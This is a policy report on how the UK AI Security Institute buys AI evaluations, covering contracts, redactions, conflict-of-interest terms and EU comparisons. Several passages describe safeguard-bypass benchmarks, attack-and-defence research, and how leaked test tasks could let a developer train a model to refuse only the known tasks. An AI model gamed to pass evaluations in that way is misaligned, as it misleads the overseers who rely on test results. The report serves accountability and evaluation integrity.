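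Direct award also helps the firms that win early. Four companies worked on safeguards or hacking in the winter of 2024, and three of them (Gray Swan, Pattern Labs and Faculty) later won contracts through the purchasing system. They may have been the best bidders, but they had also spent two or three months learning what AISI wanted.

### From direct awards to mini-competitions

DSIT changed its method in the spring of 2024. A buyer using a purchasing system can hold a mini-competition among the suppliers already admitted to it. Contracts Finder uses the same label for these competitions and for direct purchases, so the label doesn't prove that rivals took part, but the bid deadlines suggest they could have. The clearest evidence of competition comes from the £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research organisation. DSIT reported 18 tenders, 13 from small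 and medium-sized businesses, in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). It gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%.

Gray Swan's £440,000 contract was among the first under the new method. DSIT (2024) wanted a series of private capture-the-flag hacking tasks, longer exercises that simulate a whole attack, and a benchmark of how easily attackers can get AI agents to bypass their own safeguards. It described the hacking tasks as "building on our existing work". If "our" referred to AISI, any bidder could have built on that work once AISI shared it. If DSIT had copied the phrase from Gray Swan's proposal, the work was the firm's own, perhaps from its direct award a few months earlier, and a new bidder would have been at a disadvantage.

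Two Pattern Labs notices almost certainly describe separate contracts, worth £918,875 in total. Both contracts ran from 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025, and their values were nearly identical, at £459,000 and £459,875. However, they have different reference numbers, closing dates and titles, and DSIT asked for different work. Under the first, which BidStats lists as *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024), DSIT (2024) commissioned a plan for a full set of evaluations, the evaluations themselves, and advice on using them. Under the second, which BidStats lists as *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards*, DSIT (2024) sought new attacks on AI systems, code for defending against them, and collections of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

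DSIT published duplicate notices on 13 November 2024 for Faculty's £298,630 contract, both with the same tender number. Contracts Finder marks the earlier notice (DSIT, 2024) as replaced. Under the later one (DSIT, 2024), Faculty would map the safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems and the ways an attacker might get past them. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), the signed order, confirms the dates and the price. It also names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, that appear in neither notice, so anyone checking for conflicts of interest from the notices alone would have missed them.

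AISI bought its cyber ranges separately. DSIT paid £590,500 to Hack The Box, which runs an online training platform for hackers, for a range imitating critical national infrastructure (DSIT, 2025). It paid £999,600 to "SpecOpsInc" for a range imitating a company network (DSIT, 2025). That name is probably a garbled form of SpecterOps, which says it built ranges for AISI. The two specifications were nearly identical, but the second contract cost about 70% more and lasted seven weeks instead of six months. The difference might reflect a larger network, more tasks or the adaptation of an existing product. DSIT published no quantities, so the two prices can't be compared.

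Before Rethink Priorities got its £5 million contract, DSIT paid it £545,000 for capture-the-flag tasks that each test a single skill an attacker would need (DSIT, 2025). The smaller contract's title, which Stotles lists as *WP 2 Private Capture the Flag Evaluations*, confirms that AISI wanted to keep the tasks private. The larger contract was first estimated at £2.5 million, and DSIT gave no reason for doubling it.

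DSIT took longer to disclose the contracts it awarded with more competition. It announced the four direct awards of early 2024, for safeguards and hacking work, within about two weeks of their start. It announced the SpecOpsInc contract eight weeks after the work had ended, and the smaller Rethink Priorities contract two days after its work had ended. Both announcements came too late for outsiders to usefully object that a supplier had a conflict of interest.

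### Intermediaries and the planned framework

AISI also paid other organisations to help it find evaluations. DSIT gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, with the aim of "massively" increasing the number in AISI's collection (DSIT, 2025). DSIT did not say who built the evaluations or how much of the money they received. It published the notice in October 2025, six months after the contract ended. Capgemini, a large consultancy, had a £1,875,000 contract as a "Strategic Business Partner" to help AISI hire a series of partners to develop evaluations (DSIT, 2025).

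Such arrangements can save time, since one competition for an administrator replaces dozens of small ones, but they add a party that may have its own conflicts of interest. An administrator that influences which builders get money must have no ties to them, and a consultancy that also works for AI developers must keep those clients' interests out of its advice. The award notices name only the intermediary.

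The largest figure in these records, an estimated £19.5 million, was for a three-year agreement with several suppliers that DSIT said it was considering in January 2025 (*AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework*, 2025). The agreement would have covered hacking, red teaming, chemistry and biology, persuasion and other subjects. DSIT invited suppliers to a meeting that February and expected to advertise the agreement in May, but said it had no obligation to go ahead. A year later, it was still using the older kind of purchasing system when it hired RAND Europe to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to infrastructure (DSIT, 2026).

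Other money went on work around the evaluations:

- DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) records £4.9 million for Amber Labs to provide strategy services to AISI's research unit, after four tenders.
- Frontier Economics, an economics consultancy, has a two-year contract for research and analysis, which DSIT (2025) valued at £3 million.
- Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, won £5 million against one other bidder. DSIT (2025) wanted participants for about 20 studies of whether AI helps people carry out tasks they otherwise could not, and for 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people.
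- DSIT set aside £150,000 for penetration tests of up to 20 applications a year. These were separate from AISI's model evaluations.

Biology contracts also moved towards competition. Gryphon Scientific received its contract without competition in January 2024, and AISI later tendered for chemistry and biology benchmarks through RM6200, according to Stotles' *AI Safety Institute*.

DSIT was still making direct awards in October 2025, when it paid SaferAI, a French non-profit, £63,543 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk (DSIT, 2025). It again justified the award on the ground that competition was absent for technical reasons. The sum is small and the review may have been rigorous, but AISI's own department chose and paid the reviewer, the same structure that failed in Gujarat.

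Avella's contract of October 2025 relied on a different exception from the one used for Trail of Bits. This exception, in the Procurement Act 2023, lets a buyer extend an existing supplier's work when changing supplier would bring in something different or incompatible. It is a more candid justification than uniqueness because it openly relies on the advantage the supplier has from already being there. In June 2026, DSIT (2026) awarded Avella a short contract for security and programme support inside AISI because the work needed "immediate continuity". DSIT (2026) gave the firm another £47,300 in July.

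Notices under the new Act also record whether the buyer has assessed conflicts of interest. The Find a Tender notice *Centre for AI Measurement*, for a £10.5 million direct award signed in January 2026, has "Yes" in that field. The entry confirms that an assessment was prepared, but doesn't show which conflicts were found or how they were handled.

### Who builds the tests and who runs them

DSIT's specification for the two cyber ranges shows how AISI divides the work. The supplier designs the network and the tasks within it, then provides:

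- a solver for each task, which is a working solution that proves the task is possible;
- an automatic grader that reports how well the model did;
- human baselines, and an estimate of how much expertise each task requires.

The range has to work with Inspect, AISI's testing software. Suppliers do not have to build the agent, the software that lets a language model issue commands and act on the network. AISI then tests the models itself.

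This division removes some of the most direct conflicts of interest, because a supplier that never tests a particular model can't change that model's score to please its developer. AISI still chooses the token budget, interprets the results and decides whether to publish them. It can also compare suppliers. If a model did well on Gray Swan's capture-the-flag tasks and badly on similar ones from Rethink Priorities, AISI would have a reason to look for a fault in one of the task sets.

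The supplier can still affect the result through the design. A solver shows that one route works, but there may be easier routes that the designer missed or left in. A grader can miss a success or count a shortcut as a success. AISI can catch many of these faults by running the solver and reading the records of the model's attempts. The human baselines are harder to check, because repeating them means paying skilled people to attempt the same tasks. If a supplier overstates the expertise a task requires, a model that solves it will look more dangerous than it is. A firm that sells defences might benefit from that error, while a firm hoping for work from developers might prefer to see the expertise understated.

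Suppliers also want to sell the next set of tasks. A supplier that makes each set only slightly harder than the last will get more orders, because models will solve each set sooner. AISI would struggle to prove that a supplier had done this deliberately, since even honest designers find it difficult to predict how fast models will improve.

Advice raises a different problem, because a contractor may have to argue for the quality of its own work. Under the £459,000 contract, Pattern Labs had to decide which abilities AISI should measure, design evaluations for them, and justify its set as comprehensive. AISI would need its own experts, or another supplier, to check that justification. DSIT also asked the firm for feedback on other evaluations that the department produced, which competitors could have contributed to.

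The division is less clear in safeguards research. Pattern Labs' £459,875 contract called for experiments on attacks and defences, with the firm's researchers meeting an AISI researcher every week. Faculty was to examine the defences of particular commercial systems. Both firms were themselves studying safeguards, so an interest in a developer's success could influence their findings more directly than if they were designing a range.

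### Keeping the tasks away from models

Leaks are the other remaining risk. To prevent one kind, DSIT's specification bars suppliers from testing the details of a task "on any model with logging", meaning any model whose operator records what users send to it. A supplier has good reasons to try a new task on a leading model, for instance to see whether the task is too easy or whether the grader works. But if the supplier uses an ordinary commercial service, the developer may receive a copy of the task and perhaps the solution.

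If that text ended up in training data, AISI could mistake the next model's memory of the task for greater hacking ability. A developer that learned from the leak which tasks the government used could also make its model look safer by training it to refuse those requests but not similar ones.

The rule makes it harder for the supplier to gauge how difficult its tasks are for models. It can still try them on a model running on its own computers, or on a service that keeps no record, but the most capable models are often available only through their developers. The supplier may therefore have to judge difficulty mainly from human attempts, which is another reason the baselines matter.

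It also covers only the period when the supplier is building the task. To run the test, AISI has to show the task to a model, and an unreleased model will often be on the developer's computers. The developer has the most to gain from seeing the task, so unless it agrees not to keep or use the records, AISI's test could leak what the supplier had protected.

Breaches would be difficult to detect. The evidence would be in the developer's logs, which AISI could not normally see, and a suspiciously good score might just mean that the model had improved. AISI could withhold some tasks and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks AISI had already used. A large gap between sets of similar difficulty would suggest a leak, though it would not show whether the supplier, the developer or AISI had caused it.

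The rule also does not cover what the supplier's staff remember. An engineer who has spent six months designing attacks on a simulated infrastructure network could later build a similar network for a developer without copying a file or entering any part of the original task into a model.

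## What the published contracts specify and what they withhold

The government's contract notices give prices and dates but few of the supplier's commitments. Most of those commitments are in the order form, which creates each contract under RM6200, the government's purchasing system for AI. DSIT has published some order forms nearly in full and others with even the subject of the contract removed. But the standard terms for these contracts are public, so readers can work out what a supplier must do about a conflict of interest and what DSIT can do if the supplier does nothing.

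### How an order form works

The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), which was the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026, runs RM6200 and publishes its standard documents. RM6200's official page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists Core Terms, 12 joint schedules and 23 order schedules, on subjects from insurance to "secret matters". The Core Terms are the standard clauses that apply to every contract. The buyer chooses the schedules it needs, fills in the blanks on the form and can add its own special terms.

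The documents that make up a contract may contradict one another, so each form sets their order of precedence. In RAND Europe's contract of December 2025, DSIT put the form itself and any special terms first, then the definitions, the other schedules, the Core Terms and, near the bottom, RAND Europe's own bid.

DSIT's ranking of the contract documents affects what the public can see. Clause 16.3 of the Core Terms, which the Crown Prosecution Service reproduced with an order form in 2024, lets a buyer decide how much of a contract to release, and the decision "does not need to be reasonable". But Joint Schedule 4 of RAND Europe's contract requires DSIT to act reasonably when it seeks to protect the firm's sensitive information. If the two conflicted, the schedule would prevail because DSIT ranked it higher.

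Order Schedule 20, the specification, describes the work. For RAND Europe's work on monitoring AI risks to infrastructure, DSIT set dates for five deliverables, from a project schedule in January 2026 to a finished toolkit in late June. It also required weekly written progress reports and approval of the final outputs by three people on its side. Publishing this specification could not help a developer prepare for a test, because RAND Europe was not testing a model. DSIT might reasonably publish less about a hacking exercise.

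The specification also calls for "independent quality assurance" of everything RAND Europe delivers, perhaps by an outside academic. But RAND Europe arranges this itself, so the reviewer would depend on the firm being reviewed. DSIT's right to see all the data behind the outputs and do its own checks is a better safeguard.

The forms put little financial pressure on suppliers to do the work well. The Core Terms link each side's maximum liability to the estimated charges for the year, and neither side can recover indirect losses. If a careless evaluation helped a dangerous model reach the public, the government could not expect the supplier to pay for most of the harm. DSIT also marked service credits, which reduce the price when a supplier performs badly, as not applicable to RAND Europe, Trail of Bits and Faculty. It can still withhold payment for undelivered work or hire a different supplier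 next time.

One payment term could encourage weaker testing. In a form for Faculty, DSIT required the company to pay its own computing costs up to a ceiling and agreed to reimburse anything above it. Below the ceiling, every additional run would reduce Faculty's profit. If the contract involved testing models, Faculty had a reason to give them fewer attempts, which tends to make a model look less capable. DSIT removed the ceiling and the subject of the contract from the published form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term affected any testing.

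Joint Schedule 4 lists the information that the supplier considers commercially sensitive and how long it should stay confidential. RAND Europe lists its technical bid, its cost breakdown and contact details, each with the duration "The Contract", which presumably means until the contract ended in July 2026. In the Crown Prosecution Service's contract with Kainos, a software company, the rate card and price breakdown are to stay confidential permanently. Listing information in the schedule does not by itself exempt it from the Freedom of Information Act.

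### Two contracts with Trail of Bits

DSIT removed almost every identifying detail from an RM6200 order form for Trail of Bits, including the subject, dates and price. The form still shows that Trail of Bits had to report weekly and that DSIT paid it monthly.

DSIT treated similar details differently in other forms, as the table shows. "S 40" and "s 43" are the sections of the Freedom of Information Act that it cited when it removed information.

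| Item | Trail of Bits, date removed | Trail of Bits, Sept 2023 | Faculty, Oct 2024 | Faculty, Dec 2024 | RAND Europe, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Removed, s 43 | Given | Given | Removed, s 43 | Given |
| Start and end dates | Removed, s 43 | Given | Given | Removed, s 40 | Given |
| Price | Removed, s 43 | Removed, s 43 | £298,630 | Removed, s 43 | Removed, s 43, but £350,000 budget given |
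| Supplier's address | Removed, s 40 | Given | Given | Removed, s 40 | Given |
| Subcontractors | None | None | Two | None | None |
| Special terms | None | None | None | Reuse of Faculty's work | Left blank |
| Sensitive items listed | Supplier's fee | No list | In a separate schedule | Supplier's fee | Bid, cost breakdown, contact details |

How much a form withholds has no obvious relation to how sensitive the work is. RAND Europe's form is the most complete of the five, though it is the only one with a security marking ("Official-Sensitive"). The heavily redacted Trail of Bits form lists only the supplier's fee as commercially sensitive, but DSIT cited commercial interests when it removed the subject and dates.

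Notices record four contracts between DSIT and Trail of Bits, and the redacted form could belong to any of three. Two of these are from the summer of 2023 and lasted four weeks and two weeks. The third is a safeguards evaluation that DSIT (2024) dated from 1 January to 1 April 2024. The redacted form almost certainly does not belong to the other contract, from September and October 2023, because that contract has its own form, DSIT's *Framework Award Form* (2023).

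The form best matches the safeguards evaluation, because monthly payments suit a three-month contract better than one of a few weeks. But nothing in its text proves the connection, and the form could belong to a contract outside these four. Each notice on Contracts Finder has a place for attachments, so someone who downloads a form from its notice will know which contract it created.

If the form belongs to the safeguards evaluation, DSIT may have used RM6200's paperwork without following its procedure. GCA instructs buyers to filter the suppliers by category and then invite all those that remain to bid. DSIT entered "not applicable" on the form for the filter categories, and it awarded the safeguards evaluation without competition.

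The Faculty form dated 20 December 2024 is just as hard to match to a contract. It created a three-month contract with an option for three more months, so it does not fit the Faculty contract that began in November. It would fit Faculty's contract of January to April 2024 if the year on the form is a typing error. It may also be for a separate contract.

The public notices include much of what DSIT removed from the forms. DSIT (2023) announced the value of the autumn contract with Trail of Bits, £406,100, but removed the price from the form. That redaction protected nothing if the entry contained only the total, though it may have kept day rates from competitors if the entry listed them too. RAND Europe's form is a clearer example. DSIT removed both the total and the payment for each deliverable, but published the total, £348,959, in the notice, so only the individual payments are still secret.

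### The two exemptions

Section 40 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. When someone requests another person's data, the main question is whether releasing it would break data protection law. Deciding this usually involves weighing the reasons for disclosure against the person's privacy. Section 40 is a sound basis for removing signatures, phone numbers and the names of junior officials.

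Section 40, which covers personal data, is a poor basis for some of DSIT's redactions. A company is not a living person, so its registration number and business address are not normally personal data. DSIT cited section 40 to remove Trail of Bits' address from one form but printed the address in another form and in its notices. It also cited the section to remove the start and end dates of Faculty's contract, which are not about a person. It removed RAND Europe's entire bid as personal data. The bid probably contained details of individual staff, but section 40 would not cover the rest, and section 43 might have protected only some of that material.

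Section 43 covers trade secrets and other information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. That could be the supplier, or DSIT itself if future suppliers would charge more once they knew what it had paid. Even then, DSIT can withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must disclose. The forms give only a section number beside each redaction, so readers can't tell how DSIT weighed the public interest.

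DSIT may have had security reasons for withholding the subject of a Trail of Bits contract. If so, section 24 of the Act, which covers national security, would have been the more natural exemption, but DSIT did not cite it in any of the five forms.

### Challenging a redaction

DSIT makes the first decision on whether to withhold text, and the Core Terms allow it to consult the supplier but do not give the supplier a veto. Because DSIT published these forms on its own initiative, anyone who wants the missing text has to request it under freedom of information law. DSIT normally has 20 working days to reply and must explain any refusal. The requester can then ask for an internal review and, if that fails, complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner, the regulator. Either side can appeal against the Commissioner's decision to the First-tier Tribunal.

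Tribunals have sometimes been sceptical of public bodies that withhold prices. The National Maritime Museum refused to reveal what it had paid an artist, partly because it was negotiating with another artist. In *John Connor Press Associates v Information Commissioner* (2006), the tribunal said that withholding the price required a real and significant risk of commercial harm, which the museum had not shown. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), the tribunal ordered the council to release its agreement with the airline Ryanair on airport charges. It accepted that disclosure could harm the council's commercial interests but found that the public interest favoured disclosure. It would not speculate about harm to Ryanair, which had given no evidence of any.

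These rulings do not bind later tribunals, and the outcome can depend on how recent a price is and how much detail the requester wants. DSIT would find it very hard to defend withholding a total it has already announced. It would have a better case for withholding the payment for each of RAND Europe's deliverables, because a competitor could use those figures to undercut the firm on a similar project. That case has probably weakened since July 2026, when the confidentiality period in the contract's schedule appears to have ended.

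### What suppliers must declare

Under clause 32 of the Core Terms, a supplier must ensure that neither it nor its staff have an actual or potential conflict of interest, and must promptly give the buyer details if one arises or seems likely. The buyer can then end the contract immediately or take any other steps it thinks necessary. The clause applies when the buyer reasonably believes that the financial or personal duties of the supplier or its staff conflict with what the supplier owes the buyer.

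Suppose OpenAI pays a security firm to test a model, and AISI then asks the same firm to help test that model. The firm would owe duties to both clients, so it would be wise to tell AISI, which could decide whether those duties conflict. The disclosure requirement is less clear for a firm that has no current contract with OpenAI but hopes to win one. Hoping for future work is not obviously a duty, although it is one of the main reasons an evaluator might be lenient. The clause also does not require suppliers to list their clients, so a firm that sincerely believes it can serve both sides may never mention the possible conflict.

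Clause 8 could cover some of what clause 32 leaves out. The supplier guarantees that it has no other contractual obligations likely to seriously affect its ability to do the work. It repeats this guarantee with each delivery and must notify the buyer immediately if the guarantee stops being true. A firm might have to notify the buyer if, for example, a confidentiality agreement with a developer prevented it from telling AISI about a relevant weakness in that developer's model.

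### What the buyer can do

If a supplier breaches the conflict clause, the buyer can terminate the contract immediately and make the supplier pay the reasonable cost of replacing the remaining work. The buyer can also terminate if the supplier gets a new controlling owner without the buyer's advance approval. DSIT could therefore end a contract if an AI developer bought the security firm during the contract.

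Termination does little about an evaluation that AISI has already used, and may leave AISI without a supplier in the middle of a project. The Core Terms also include milder remedies, which let the buyer make the supplier replace a member of staff the buyer considers unsuitable, or request a plan to correct a breach. DSIT can also end a contract without giving a reason, but it must give 90 days' notice, so that right is useless for a contract like SpecOpsInc's, which lasted only seven weeks.

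The standard definitions, which the Department of Health and Social Care included in a 2023 contract with Faculty, also let the buyer audit suspected breaches of several clauses, including the one on conflicts. The buyer does not have to tell the supplier what it is looking for. Suppliers must keep their records for seven years, so DSIT could investigate a conflict it learned about long after the contract had ended. However, these powers help only if someone gives DSIT a reason to suspect a breach.

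DSIT may not have had any of these rights under its largest contract with Trail of Bits, a £406,100 agreement for six weeks of cyber evaluations. The contract's form lists the documents that make up the agreement, including the specification and prices, but not the Core Terms, and it marks the joint schedules as not used. The specification seems to have contained some contractual terms, since the form refers to it for insurance, and it may also have covered conflicts.

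### Ownership, confidentiality and publicity

Under clause 9, the buyer owns whatever the supplier creates for the contract, and the supplier can use it only to carry out the contract. The supplier keeps anything it already owned but must give the buyer a permanent licence to use it. If a firm that sells ready-made cyber ranges adapts one for AISI, AISI will own the new parts, but the firm can still sell the original to a developer to practise on.

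The special term in Faculty's December form gives the supplier more freedom. AISI owns the work, but Faculty has a permanent licence to reuse it if it tells AISI beforehand and AISI doesn't refuse with reasonable justification. This gives AISI a chance to stop Faculty from selling the same attack tools to a developer whose models AISI is testing. The term doesn't stop Faculty from working for that developer with different tools.

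Under clause 15, neither side may use the other's confidential information for anything outside the contract. That could cover an engineer who rebuilt one of AISI's private tasks from memory, but it would be hard to prove that the engineer had relied on AISI's confidential information rather than ordinary experience.

Suppliers also need written consent before they publicise any part of a contract. Outsiders therefore cannot count on security firms to announce their work for AISI, and must rely mainly on DSIT to learn when a firm is working for both the government and a developer. The government, by contrast, can disclose a supplier's confidential information if it reasonably considers this necessary for its public functions, or if Parliament asks.

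### No published term on work for developers

None of the five DSIT forms contains a special term about work for AI developers, and RAND Europe's specification does not mention such work either. Other specifications may cover the subject, and suppliers may have made promises about it in their bids. The five forms cover only Trail of Bits, Faculty and RAND Europe, so they do not show what DSIT agreed with Pattern Labs or Gray Swan, where the question matters more.

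DSIT could easily have added such a term, because the Core Terms expressly allow buyers to write their own. When the Department of Health and Social Care hired Faculty in 2023 to provide a platform for medical imaging software, it rewrote several standard clauses, set a separate liability cap for data protection and required the company to hold a particular security certificate before starting work.

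The Faculty contract of autumn 2024 covered the safeguards of commercial AI systems, and DSIT said the winning bidder would be "a significant strategic collaborator" of AISI's safeguards team. A term on the supplier's dealings with AI developers would have suited this contract, but DSIT entered "None" under special terms. Clause 32 still applied, though a special term could have settled in advance which clients Faculty had to disclose and whether it could examine a client's model.

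Banning suppliers from all work for developers would probably be a mistake. It could exclude the firms with the most experience of testing advanced models, and a small security firm might reasonably refuse to give up most of its market for a contract lasting a few months. DSIT could instead require suppliers to list their relevant clients and to keep staff who test a developer's models for AISI off that developer's account for a fixed period. This would still burden suppliers, but much less than a ban.

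### The Procurement Act 2023

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025 and strengthened the rules on conflicts among people who act for the buyer, including officials, ministers and outside advisers who influence a purchase. The buyer must look for conflicts and prevent them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If a conflict gives a supplier an unfair advantage that nobody can remove, the buyer must exclude that supplier.

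The buyer must also keep the conflicts assessment mentioned in its notices under review. If a reasonable person might wrongly believe there is a conflict, the assessment must describe how the buyer will show there is none. This resembles the appearance standard that auditors use. However, the buyer does not have to publish the assessment.

These rules would cover a consultancy that helps AISI choose its suppliers while also working for one of the bidders. They do not directly cover a security firm that earns money from a developer whose model it will help AISI test, unless the firm also influenced the purchase. The buyer has to address that conflict in the contract.

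The Act also requires buyers to publish a copy of most contracts worth more than £5 million, normally within 90 days of signing. Most of AISI's contracts with security firms have been worth less than £500,000. A buyer can withhold information to protect national security, and can withhold commercially sensitive information if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. It must generally say that it has withheld something and why, unless national security justifies keeping that secret too.

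The new rules do not apply to most of AISI's evaluation contracts. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 still govern contracts made under purchasing systems that predate the Act, including RM6200. RAND Europe's contract, which DSIT signed ten months after the Act took effect, still refers to the 2015 regulations for any changes. GCA has extended RM6200 until 23 February 2029, so DSIT can keep buying evaluations under the older rules until then. The 2015 regulations require buyers to deal with conflicts among their own staff, but not to confirm in each notice that they have prepared a conflicts assessment.

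### What could safely be public

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves, because publishing tasks, solutions or new attack methods could spoil a test and help real attackers. Readers can judge whether a supplier is independent without seeing this material, as long as they know that someone with no stake in the result has reviewed the tasks.

That argument doesn't apply to a general description of the work. DSIT (2024) described the kinds of private hacking tasks it wanted without revealing any of them, and it did the same for a cyber range. Readers need a contract's subject and dates to find out whether the supplier was also working for a developer at the time, and on what. If even a general description would expose a secret operation, DSIT could withhold it on national security grounds.

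DSIT already publishes the total contract price in the notices, which helps readers estimate how much a supplier depends on the government. Day rates and the prices of unsuccessful bids reveal little about independence, and competitors could exploit them, so DSIT has a good reason to keep them confidential for a few years. But the ceiling on Faculty's computing costs could affect how thoroughly the company tested a model, so DSIT could release such figures with the results, when a developer could no longer use them to prepare for the test.

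DSIT should normally name subcontractors, since they can have conflicts of interest too. It has less reason to name every tester, because naming people who develop attacks may expose them to harassment or hostile intelligence services. But without names, readers cannot spot a tester who has just left the developer. DSIT could publish the rules on recent employment and confirm that the team met them, rather than list former employers, because even that list might identify someone in a team of three or four people.

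Special terms about ownership, reuse and other clients rarely contain anything that would help an attacker or a competitor, and publishing them would let readers compare suppliers. If DSIT allowed one security firm to reuse its tasks and refused another, it could explain why.

Declarations of conflicts would be the most useful documents to publish, but they may contain someone else's secrets. A firm might have to reveal that it was testing a model the developer had not announced. DSIT could wait until the model's release, then publish the developer's name, the type of work and the steps it took to manage the conflict. DSIT would have little reason to wait if the developer's relationship with the firm was already public. Clause 15 would probably allow publication if DSIT reasonably considered it necessary for its public functions, but a special term would be safer because the supplier would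 know before bidding what DSIT intended to publish.

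## 2025 and 2026: how the European Union and the United States buy evaluations

The European Commission and the US government both have rules for dealing with a supplier's ties to AI developers before they sign a contract. The Commission can treat a conflict of interest as evidence that a bidder cannot do the work properly. American officials must resolve or waive any significant conflict before awarding a contract. None of the British order forms that DSIT has published contains a term on what a supplier may do for AI developers.

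### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate these models, appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf, and demand access from the developer.

In 2025, the AI Office put out a tender for technical help with this work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives its total value as €9,080,000. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), bids were due by 25 August 2025 and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

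The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks, and their contractors have similar tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and set thresholds for the risk;
- build new evaluations that are private to the Commission;
- fit existing public evaluations into the same framework;
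- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
- carry out red teaming and other complex tests on request;
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

These contractors could have more influence than the firms that built AISI's cyber ranges. A firm that helps set a threshold could argue for one that another client's model would not reach. A firm that has tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement with its developer may also have to leave its most relevant information out of the briefings.

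In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI announced that it would lead the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for three years. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, announced that it had won the lot on sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination and threats to free speech. The table combines these announcements with the budgets for each lot from SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025).

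| Lot | Budget | Contractors named in the two announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | None |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | None |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
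| 6. Interface for testing agents | €1.08 million | None |

The lead contractors for the other four lots, including cyber offence, appear in neither announcement. Neither of the two known leads is a security firm. FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation, and SaferAI is the non-profit that DSIT paid to review AISI's methods of assessing risk.

SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders with EU tenders, complained that AI contracts usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but not AI. He had a commercial interest in attracting new bidders, although he offered his help for free. FAR.AI's success shows that a specialist organisation could win.

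The EU's cyber budget is small for the amount of work. DSIT paid about £1.6 million for two cyber ranges alone. If the EU's cyber lot also lasts three years, the contractor will have less than €700,000 a year for workshops, new tests, red teaming and briefings. It will probably have to rely heavily on existing tools. A security firm would have little financial reason to give up a developer's business to win the contract.

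The process was also slower than in Britain. Technopolis held its first meeting with the Commission in January 2026, at least 18 weeks after bids closed, whereas work under DSIT's security evaluation contracts started within seven to fifteen weeks.

### How the Commission treats a bidder with developer clients

EU procurement rules call ties that could harm a bidder's performance of the contract "professional conflicting interests". If the Commission finds such interests, it can reject the bidder for lacking the professional capacity to do the work, as it could a company with too little experience.

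The Commission department that includes the AI Office explained how it applies this rule in another 2025 tender, *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*. That contract was for two chatbots, one of which would explain the EU law that regulates large online platforms. Bidders, their declared subcontractors and all proposed team members had to sign a declaration about conflicts of interest and identify past and present relationships with the largest platforms and search engines, or with affiliated companies.

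The Commission presumed a conflict if anyone working on the contract had worked for, advised, represented or sat on the board of one of those companies in the three years before the bid. The bidder then had to propose measures to deal with the conflict, and the Commission could reject the bid if they were inadequate. The Commission could also check public information, and fine or exclude a bidder that made a false declaration.

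The AI safety tender may have used different wording from the chatbot clause. The same wording would not have covered some of the most important relationships, because an AI developer such as Anthropic does not run a very large online platform. The clause would need to refer to companies that provide AI models instead.

With that change, a security firm could still bid if one of its testers had spent the previous year attacking OpenAI's models for OpenAI. The firm might offer to replace the tester or to keep them away from tests of OpenAI's models. The Commission would decide whether this was enough.

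The presumption depends on who does the work, so it would not cover a team that had never worked for OpenAI, even if OpenAI supplied half the firm's revenue. The firm would still have to disclose the relationship, and the Commission could find a conflict without the presumption. But a bidder could satisfy the rule more easily by reassigning staff than by depending less on a client. The three-year test also covers only the past, so a firm that merely hopes to work for OpenAI would have nothing to declare under it. Even so, bidders must disclose more than under Britain's standard terms.

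A dispute over an earlier contract shows how much depends on the Commission's judgement. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera to help draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had complained that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would help introduce Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in French businesses in partnership with Microsoft, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

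The tender had barred conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance", but left the Commission to decide which interests those were. The consultancies' business with AI companies gave them a reason to favour lighter rules, though it doesn't show they influenced the code, which independent experts drafted. If the people working on the code had also worked for a model provider, a presumption like the one in the chatbot tender would at least have required the bidder to explain such ties.

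### Keeping the Commission's tests private

A service contract on an environmental subject from the European Commission (2025) has one clause on conflicts and professional conflicting interests and another on confidentiality. Under the Commission's usual wording, contractors must report any conflict that arises during the work and may use confidential information only to perform the contract.

Enforcement could expose private evaluation tasks to the developers being tested. If the AI Office relied on a contractor's test to find that a developer had broken the AI Act, the developer could reasonably ask to see the tasks behind the finding. A 2026 regulation on such proceedings, available on EUR-Lex, lets the developer respond to preliminary findings and gives it some access to the Commission's file, subject to business secrecy. Once the developer had seen the tasks, the AI Office could no longer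 trust them to test the developer's next model.

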